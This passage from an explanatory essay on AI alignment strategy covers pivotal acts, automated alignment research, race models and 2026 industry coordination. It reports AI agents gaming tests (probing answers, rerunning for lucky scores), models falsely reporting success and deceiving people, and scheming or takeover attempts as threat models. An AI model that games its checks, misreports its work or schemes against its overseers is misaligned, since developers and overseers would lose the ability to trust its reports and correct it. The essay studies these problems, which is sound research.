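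Yudkowsky's questions show that a shared process could still involve a lot of force, but not that a single company would use force more wisely. He also hasn't said which pivotal act he has in mind, so nobody can compare it with Critch's proposal. He often gives burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI, as an example, but says his actual idea would be easier to align and just as unacceptable politically.

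### Whether a suitable task exists

Christiano rejected the search for a single decisive act. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that aligned AI could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that an unaligned system would otherwise exploit to grow. Together these could greatly reduce the risk even if none was decisive. He also thought AI would become useful for such work well before it became catastrophically dangerous.

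Christiano also found the politics of a pivotal act unrealistic. He argued that a company powerful enough to restrict computers everywhere could also dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Choosing that route over ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence about how governments behave, which he did not think Yudkowsky had justified. A comment on *Pivotal acts means something specific* adds that the concept encourages people to look for heroic actions, although people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways.

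Yudkowsky argues that taking several smaller steps instead would leave the last reckless developer free to continue. Using AI to improve public debate, for example, might be worthwhile but would not stop a company from building a lethal system six months later. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* keeps this point but replaces the pivotal act with an "AI defense system". The defence could take many forms, but it would still need an aligned AI strong enough to protect people from unaligned ones.

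It is doubtful that any task is both decisive enough and much safer than the general problem. Arbital treats this as the central question for any limited AI. Google Maps is safe but can't be used for a pivotal act, and most tasks that would make a large difference require general intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts this and wrote in 2022 that no weak pivotal acts exist. He argued that if an act were easy enough for a harmless AI, people could probably do it already. Burning all GPUs with nanomachines is a limited job, but the machines would have to work everywhere in a very complicated world, and the AI that designed them would be able to do almost anything else.

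The plan can still be defended on the narrower ground that a task can be safer because it asks for less and comes to an end, even though the AI that performs it is extremely dangerous. *Critical review* disputes even that. Yudkowsky's plan depends on corrigibility (the AI accepting correction and control), and the review considers teaching an AI what people value more promising. If the review is right, aiming at the strawberry task may not make the problem easier.

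### Which futures need competitive AI

In 2019, Dai compared five "success stories" that AI safety researchers seemed to have in mind. The sovereign is an autonomous AI that takes over the world and runs it according to human values. The pivotal tool is Yudkowsky's genie. The corrigible contender, which is closest to Christiano's aim, is an AI that follows its users' wishes and competes effectively with every other AI, including unaligned ones. The interim improver is a limited AI that cures diseases and solves technical problems while world powers jointly hold back anything more dangerous. The research assistant helps a leading project extend its lead.

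| Success story | Capability lead required | Can the AI give up capability for safety? | Strong global coordination assumed? | Difficulty of the safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | High | Yes | No | Very high |
| Pivotal tool | High | Yes | No | Medium |
| Corrigible contender | None | No | No | High |
| Interim improver | None | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Research assistant | Low | Some | No | Low |

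Only the corrigible contender has to be fully competitive. The sovereign and the pivotal tool can be less capable because they start far ahead and then prevent competition, and the interim improver can be less capable because governments hold competitors back. Without a large lead or strong coordination, developers must either meet Christiano's demanding standard or aim for the research assistant, which allows some loss of capability but is only a step towards one of the other outcomes.

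The difficulty ratings are Dai's judgments, and Yudkowsky would be unlikely to rate his task as medium difficulty. Rohin Shah, the researcher Dai credits with the interim improver, thought coordination might or might not be necessary. A limited AI could turn out to be competitive, and the world would then need much less coordination.

### From a pivotal act to a halt

By 2021, Yudkowsky had largely lost hope that a careful team could succeed in time. In an online discussion that September, he said that even a handful of cooperating projects could not align a powerful enough AI in the two years or less before someone else destroyed the world. He was not yet campaigning for a halt. When a participant suggested using public fear to slow research, he asked what a delay would achieve if everyone still died at the end, and worried that governments would respond by building AGI themselves.

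In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide stop to large AI training runs, and in a 2025 book he and Soares argued for an international halt. They still want to prevent anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence, as a pivotal act would, but they now want governments to do this without waiting for an aligned AGI. That is closer to Critch's pivotal process, although it depends on states being willing to enforce a ban.

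The change also removes the need for a lead. Under the old plan, a careful team had to be at least 18 months ahead of a reckless three-year project. If a halt held, the reckless project could not go ahead, and researchers could spend those 18 months, or several decades, on alignment.

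## The case for aiming only at automated alignment research

Yudkowsky looked for a single task that would end the race. In 2022, Leike proposed aiming at a less ambitious task, alignment research. Developers would use existing techniques to align a system just good enough to do alignment researchers' job, then have it find the techniques that more capable systems will need. Leike called such a system a minimum viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

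Leike thought people might never find a complete solution to alignment by themselves. Under his plan, they only have to recognise a good idea when an AI proposes one, which he considered easier than having the idea. OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and use it to work on the rest of the problem, with the goal of solving alignment for superintelligent AI within four years, by mid-2027.

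Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research rather than having people do all of it. If people could work out unaided how to align a superintelligent AI, they could build an aligned AI researcher, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be such a researcher and a weaker system should be no harder to align. They might manage to align an AI researcher even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided. Automated research would probably also be faster, because human experts are slow and scarce. The argument doesn't rule out developers relying on an AI researcher they haven't aligned well enough, a risk that doesn't arise if people do all the research.

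### Why both requirements become easier

A commercial model that costs more than its rivals loses customers, but an AI that does alignment research has no customers to lose. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that such an AI could therefore bear a much larger performance tax. Suppose the alignment research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget if there were no tax. With a tax of 1,000%, the same research costs eleven times as much:

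1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

A company could afford that. Leike thought even a system 100 times as expensive might be acceptable, depending on the size of the job. At that price, research that would otherwise take 1% of the model's budget would cost as much as the model itself.

The plan works only if the tax doesn't grow much from one generation to the next. Each generation helps to align its successor, so inefficiency can compound. If alignment slowed the successor by another factor of eleven, the following round of research would require 11 × 11 = 121 times the untaxed resources, or 121% of the budget.

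Even a steady 11% of the budget would fail Christiano's condition that the share must shrink. The plan could meet that condition if each new model needs the same amount of research while budgets grow, because the same work would take only 1.1% of a budget ten times as large.

Leike also considered a one-off research effort to find a technique that works at every level of capability. The tax then matters only if it raises the cost of the research beyond what humanity can pay in time. If the research would cost $1 billion without the tax and $11 billion with it, the tax changes the outcome only if the world can raise at least $1 billion but less than $11 billion.

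If alignment research falls behind AI progress despite ample funding, developers will have to slow down or pause, which Leike expected to be very hard to coordinate. Also, only the AI researcher is exempt from competition. The methods it finds are meant for the next model, which its developer will presumably want to sell, so those methods still have to be competitive. Developers may not even use the exemption. Anthropic's recent experiments with automated research used versions of Claude, the model it sells to the public.

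Aiming only at automated alignment research makes scalability less demanding, because the AI only has to match human experts and its supervisors are experts in the same field. Christiano's party planner became dangerous once it knew more about parties than its user, but alignment researchers should be able to follow the work of an AI that is about as good at their job as they are.

### Leike's case in 2026

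Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". His essay, *Alignment is not solved*, describes how Claude took over more of his team's work during 2025. Claude came to write almost all the research code, run routine experiments mostly by itself, and do most of the reading of other models' transcripts. From early 2025, it could also pass the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

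Claude had also become better behaved. Early in 2025, models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on tests and deceived people so often that Leike wrote a worried internal memo. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By November, the scores had improved greatly, often because of simple changes to the training data. Models working as agents had essentially stopped turning against the people they worked for.

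In an informal poll that autumn, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This suggests the tools were valuable, but much less so than a human-level researcher that could be copied at will. The models have improved considerably since then.

Leike described current alignment work as being on "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear measure of success, and had made little progress. Alignment research is itself a fuzzy task, but he hoped to get around this by giving AI the many parts of the field where researchers can measure success. For the rest, AI systems could make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

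### Supervising a stronger model

Anthropic tested this approach in April on a problem from scalable oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how a weak model can train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI smarter than people. The weak model, with 0.5 billion parameters, judged which of two chat replies was better and made many mistakes. The strong model, with 4 billion, had to learn to judge well from those flawed labels.

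The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the best possible score is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different vague suggestion about where to start. The agents devised their own experiments and shared their findings. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

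The methods transferred only partly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, two subjects the agents had not worked on. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they applied the idea poorly. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data at hand, which can raise a score without producing a scalable technique.

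The agents also cheated. Some worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but none of them had predicted it. They also allowed unlimited submissions, so the agents could tune their methods to the test. The scores on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence of what the methods can do than the 0.97 result.

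The researchers could understand the agents' ideas and spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to come up with them, which supports Leike's original bet. But on this problem, they could tell from a single number whether an idea worked.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the training method.

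The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed, combined across three to five benchmarks. A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half the gap. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. The researchers then tried a leading method for each failure on a larger model. The results, as Chen and colleagues report them, were:

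| Alignment failure | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
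| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 2 times |

All ten top methods also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to the larger models.

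The experiment tested competitiveness with an automatic check that rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the check could catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the methods still passed. Any one of those drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The method that nearly eliminated reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by ten points. Leike thought a 10% tax might be prohibitive in the market, so a check this loose could pass a method that no company would want to use.

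The larger models tested scalability over a very short range. The biggest step, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, is a little over two doublings. Testing across that step can reveal whether a method relies on the quirks of one small model, especially since some of the larger models came from a different family, but not whether the method will still work once a model can recognise a test or fool its judge. Even the larger models were much weaker than the versions of Claude that audited them, whereas scalability matters most when the model is stronger than its overseers.

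A separate trial came closer to that situation. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for so little data, but Opus 4.8 was only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability (158 against 156). The record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since March 2023, so two points is less than two months of progress. The audit also covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 had been trying to fix.

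For comparison, 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, so they could not improve them. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people should build the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

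They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly rerunning the same model to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code and reviewed the suspicious cases, so it may have missed tricks that other copies of itself treated as acceptable.

### Confident assessments that are wrong

Both experiments gave the agents a number to improve, but much of alignment research has no such number. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026 by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, argues that automating this part of the research could lead developers to release a dangerous AI while sincerely believing it to be safe. The paper describes a hypothetical series of AI agents in which each generation works with human researchers to study whether the next is safe. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that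 the next generation is not scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own).

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming and that nobody sabotages anything. The danger comes from judgments that people systematically get wrong, such as how well the results of an honesty test on today's model apply to a more capable one. If developers train agents on people's approval of such judgments, the agents will learn to make the judgments people approve of, and the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice.

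AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would alert the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own measurements as evidence that unreliable work is already common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can usually catch this today, but more difficult work will be harder to check.

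An assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose the chance that a new model is scheming looks like 50% at first. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%, because

1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) = 1/1,025

Suppose there is still a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, and so provide no evidence. In that case the chance of scheming remains 50%, which alone adds five percentage points to the total. The real risk is then about fifty times the assessment's estimate, even though each study was carried out without error.

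A reader of *Alignment is not solved* similarly objected that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, while copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The reader added that research involves small judgments throughout, even in writing code or choosing what to plot, so people can't pick out the doubtful parts and check only those.

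### Research that is unsafe to verify

Scientists have often corrected false beliefs they had held for decades. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an ether, and they gave the idea up after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because the decisive experiment is to release the AI and see what it does.

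*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, originally a note for AISI's alignment team, argues that capabilities can be tested directly with less danger than alignment can. A developer can train an AI to make money with a pretend trading account, then with a real one, then by running a company. Each step carries more financial and legal risk but gives more direct feedback, and a failure is usually survivable. Safe tests of alignment are indirect, because failing a direct test could be catastrophic. If this difference persists as AI improves, automated alignment research could work and still fall too far behind capabilities research.

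One reply is that reviewers will learn to discount research by AI. If they give each result a tenth of its usual weight, they will need about ten times as much research. By Leike's arithmetic, that would raise the cost from 1% of the budget to 10%, which a developer could afford. At a thousandth of the usual weight, the research would cost ten times as much as the model. But if all the results share an error, discounting them and doing more of the same research would not correct it.

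Commenters on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a link to Leike's 2022 post, disagreed about how well anyone can judge alignment proposals. One critic imagined 2²⁰⁰ proposals that would look promising to a reviewer, of which only 2¹⁰⁰ would work. In that case, an AI that searched only for promising-looking proposals would almost never find one that works. A defender answered that the same argument would apply equally to human authors, who nevertheless produce good work. The critic replied that human authors can examine their own reasoning and aren't usually selected for their ability to fool a reviewer.

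The answer therefore depends a good deal on how developers train the AI. Training it to win approval invites the problem the critic described, while training it to imitate honest researchers would at least reduce that problem. Another participant pointed out that reviewers can miss some good proposals, since an AI can always write more, but must avoid accepting a bad one. Leike's plan can therefore use very cautious reviewers, a practical benefit of tolerating a large tax.

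Carlsmith proposes first automating the two kinds of research that people can judge best. In the easiest kind to judge, researchers try to improve a number, as in both of Anthropic's experiments. In normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but they can test those interpretations with new experiments. He would then use the automated researchers to find better ways of judging conceptual research, for example by running large numbers of experiments on debate or studying what happens inside models that claim to be honest.

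Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances. But he accepts that any case for its safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment about risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect serious errors at this step. They agree with Carlsmith that research on oversight and on how training generalises could help, but see an unsolved problem in each. Existing oversight methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. Training an AI on easier tasks might also teach it to make the hard judgments well, but developers can't confirm this unless they can predict how training generalises or evaluate those judgments directly.

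Carlsmith also expects commercial incentives to help somewhat. Companies want AI that can develop drugs or business strategies, and they can't rely on it for either unless they can tell good work from bad. Their methods for doing so might carry over to alignment, though they could arrive too late, and conceptual research may remain harder to judge than any work companies need.

Scheming would make all of this harder, because an AI could deliberately hide flaws in its research. Carlsmith would still consider using such an AI for work that people can check very thoroughly, but only until the research lets them rule scheming out.

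### Whether scalability can wait

Leike's plan postpones the scalability requirement. The technique that aligns the first automated alignment researcher doesn't have to work on a superintelligence, as long as that researcher finds a better technique in time. Christiano didn't want to depend on later insights, but Leike accepts that dependence and tries to make new insights plentiful and easy to get.

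There could be a great many automated researchers. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 years of work in a year. But the essay acknowledges that their task is in one sense harder than ours, because they would have to align a superintelligence, while we have to align an AI that is not much smarter than we are.

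They could do it in small steps, with each generation aligning a slightly more capable successor. Every step would have to succeed. If each has a 95% chance, ten in a row have about a 60% chance, and at 99% the chance is about 90%. Developers would need good reason to trust the whole series, including the later steps that people can no longer check. This still requires scalability, but of the research process instead of a single technique. The August experiment tested one such step, with a model barely weaker than the one it was aligning.

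Carlsmith distinguishes building an automated alignment researcher from handing the research over to it completely. After building one, people could still review its work and step in when they found a problem, even if it had become better at the research than they were. More review would make errors less likely but slow the research down.

Carlsmith warns that the plan could also fail if a developer builds a trustworthy AI researcher but gives it too few chips or too little time to finish the job. He therefore considers restraint in developing more capable AI extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds. For example, if the research takes six months and the leading developer is only four months ahead, its rivals will also have to delay building more capable AI.

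## The case for changing what developers must pay

If every developer has to accept the same delay or expense, none of them falls behind. Suppose two companies each spend $100 to provide an AI service, and alignment adds $20. If only one of them pays for alignment, the other can undercut it by $20. If the law makes both pay, customers face higher prices, but neither company has an advantage. A government can therefore make an expensive technique competitive without improving it, because competitiveness depends on the law and what rivals do as well as on the technique.

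### Pollution, cars and medicines

A factory that filters its smoke has higher costs than one that doesn't, and most of the benefit goes to its neighbours, so few owners would install filters voluntarily. When a government requires filters everywhere, owners can install them without losing business to competitors that don't. Governments treat product safety in much the same way. A drug company can't gain an advantage by skipping clinical trials, because regulators won't let it sell the drug.

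In June, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed similar rules for AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants the most capable models to be rigorously tested and audited, as cars, aircraft and drugs are. Governments would block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Such a rule could also give developers a commercial reason to reduce the alignment tax, because if every model has to pass the same test, the company that passes most cheaply has an advantage.

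The comparison has weaknesses. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a very capable model is aligned, so developers might pay to pass tests that have little to do with safety. A government can also keep out imported cars that break its rules, but not the effects of an AI catastrophe that starts abroad.

Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to suit themselves. A $10 million test adds 0.1% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion, and doubles the costs of one that spends $10 million. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei thought both sides of this argument were oversimplified, because the effect depends on the content of the regulation. He said Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies. A rule could exempt small developers, though that helps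 only if they aren't the most inclined to take risks.

### The pressure to copy shortcuts

Kokotajlo gave a reason to worry about competition even if alignment cost developers little. The argument starts from the fear that, in a future economy full of competing AI systems, the most efficient designs will crowd out all the others. Anyone who kept time for art, philosophy or leisure would lose out to those who gave them up and produced more. Kokotajlo argued that the same reasoning applies to any plan in which aligned AI has to compete with unaligned AI, because at least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by cutting ethical corners that the aligned ones won't.

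Suppose a rival's unaligned sales agent sells 5% more by deceiving customers. A company with an honest agent can look for an honest method that works as well, accept lower sales, or let its agent deceive people too. If it finds no such method and can't survive lower sales, it has to allow deception. Better alignment research can't remove this cost, because the cost comes from the honesty that people wanted. A law that punishes deceptive selling can remove it by taking away the rival's extra 5%.

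Kokotajlo thought the gains from such shortcuts might be small, and so matter only where competition over cost and performance is extremely intense. Ruthless systems also need time to crowd out the rest. A contest that depends mostly on who finishes first leaves less time for that, but also less time for alignment. Kokotajlo suggested that the best hope might be something in between.

Even perfect rules would leave part of the problem. Christiano told an interviewer that competitive pressure was, in a sense, the only reason there was a problem, but then guessed that a world where nobody had to hurry might still have about a third of the problem, because most people want nicer things next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical.

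### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

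A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Take five teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1. If they all choose the same level of safety, each has a 20% chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by one percentage point:

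- Its chance of winning rises by one point. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*.
- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster. This costs 20% × 0.01 = 0.002.

The cut pays whenever *s* is above 20%, so the teams keep cutting until they reach 20%, and the chance of disaster is 80%. No team can then do better by changing its own choice, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The general formula is

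*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams instead of five, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and half the enmity, it is 60%.

The race is bad for the teams themselves. Each has a 20% chance of winning with an AI that has a 20% chance of being safe, for an expected payoff of 0.04. If a rule required all five to make their AI fully safe, they would all bear the same burden, so each would still have a 20% chance of winning and its expected payoff would be 0.20.

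But the rule would need enforcement. If one team secretly cut its safety to 80%, its chance of winning would double to 40% and its expected payoff would rise to 0.32.

Enforcement may itself add risk if it reveals what teams can do, because Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, there is no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all teams know each other's capabilities as well. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Safety inspectors would therefore do well to keep what they learn about capability confidential.

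### When developers spend the saving on speed

The teams in this model have to build something immediately. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can also wait until they understand a technology better. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and may move up a level after each round. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or wait. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to win the race but less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

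A disaster costs both states 1. Losing the race costs *e*, which is less than 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. In one example, *e* is 0.3, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and the leader's weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Stafford and colleagues then vary the danger of the most powerful version, and find that the states' behaviour changes at about 17% and 20%. Calculating the overall risk from their other settings gives:

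| Chance that a state's most powerful version causes a disaster | What the states do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately. | 17% |
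| 5% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately. | 5% |

Safety research that reduces the danger from 21% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely, because the states no longer think waiting is worthwhile. This is risk compensation, in which people use a safer technology less carefully. Once both states are deploying their most powerful version, they can't become any less cautious, so reducing the danger from 16% to 5% lowers the overall risk by more than two-thirds.

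These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, so they may understate the risk. If an enforceable agreement required both states to keep waiting after the danger fell to 16%, the overall risk would stay at about 4%.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) found a milder form of risk compensation in a model of three AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. The companies initially use half their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk to 63% if the companies kept the same pace. Instead, they raise capability research to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66% and they lose about a quarter of the benefit.

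Stafford and colleagues also found that the state that is behind can be the more dangerous one. It will take more risk if losing would be very bad and its inferior technology has a decent chance of winning. If it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in people who played a simplified race. An exemption for smaller developers could therefore apply to the companies with the most reason to skimp on safety.

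### Why a lower tax makes agreement easier

Agreements are hardest to reach between countries, which have no common authority to enforce them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. There are also many possible participants. A 2020 survey cited in the paper found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

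Some agreements could hold without an outside enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps its promise because breaking it would mean losing the benefit. But when the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large.

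Cheaper alignment would help by making it less tempting to cheat. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets *μ* in Armstrong and colleagues' model as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Halving the cost of safety therefore doubles *μ*. Suppose the same five hostile teams have agreed on full safety, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.20, and one secretly cuts its safety to 80%:

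| Cost of full safety | Safety the teams would choose without an agreement | Cheater's chance of winning | Cheater's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 20% | 40% | 0.32 |
| Half | 40% | 30% | 0.24 |
| One-fifth | 100% | 24% | 0.19 |

At half the original cost, the teams still need an agreement, but it is much easier to enforce. If inspectors catch half of all cheaters, the fine needed to deter a team from cheating falls from 0.24 to 0.08. At one-fifth of the original cost, teams gain nothing by cheating and choose full safety without an agreement. Technical research and regulation can therefore support each other.

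In this model, lowering the safety tax always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero, because the teams can't respond by deploying something more dangerous. When they can respond that way, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, a lower tax must be paired with a rule that stops developers from using the savings to move faster.

Governments could also change the price of computing power, but the effects are hard to predict. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. Under many assumptions, it is better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will sacrifice less safety to keep up.

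### How much developers might pay voluntarily

Christiano estimated that alignment would get 5% to 50% of total investment in a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, who expected a race to the bottom. Christiano thought concern about the danger would delay AI by three to six months if the danger seemed significant but fairly subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case among the futures that worried him most. Longer delays would be difficult for institutional, political and social reasons.

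Alfour agreed about the delays, and gave much of the credit to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind being both concerned and in the lead. But he expected alignment to get only 1% to 5% of investment. He also doubted that the money would achieve much, because funders struggle to recognise good alignment research and can't easily distinguish it from spending on public relations.

Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about what evidence would persuade companies to slow down. Christiano expected to see failed attempts by AI systems to take control, or convincing laboratory demonstrations of the danger, and thought the leading companies would respond. Alfour thought a capable AI would not try to take control until it expected to succeed.

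For a developer that spends $10 billion, Christiano's range is $500 million to $5 billion and Alfour's is $100 million to $500 million. The delays are easier than the dollar amounts to compare with what alignment might require. If prices fell at Epoch AI's average rate, a delay of three to six months would be long enough to offset a doubling of running costs. That delay would be far too short for Yudkowsky's careful team, which needs an extra 18 months on a three-year project, though Christiano's longer estimate might be enough.

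### What the events of 2026 change

Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing.

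According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. The offer requires nothing of Anthropic until such verification exists and its rivals agree.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow progress, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, which puts it at a disadvantage, but they object to private agreements on "collective restraint", which would remove that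 disadvantage. If they win, it will become more expensive for companies to coordinate but not to race. The plaintiffs don't oppose public regulation, so their objection wouldn't apply to a law that bound every company.

Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty. In his essay, he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. A waiver would lower the legal risk of talking, but it wouldn't make any developer pay for alignment. The companies would still have to agree on terms and find a way to enforce them. President Trump rejected their calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

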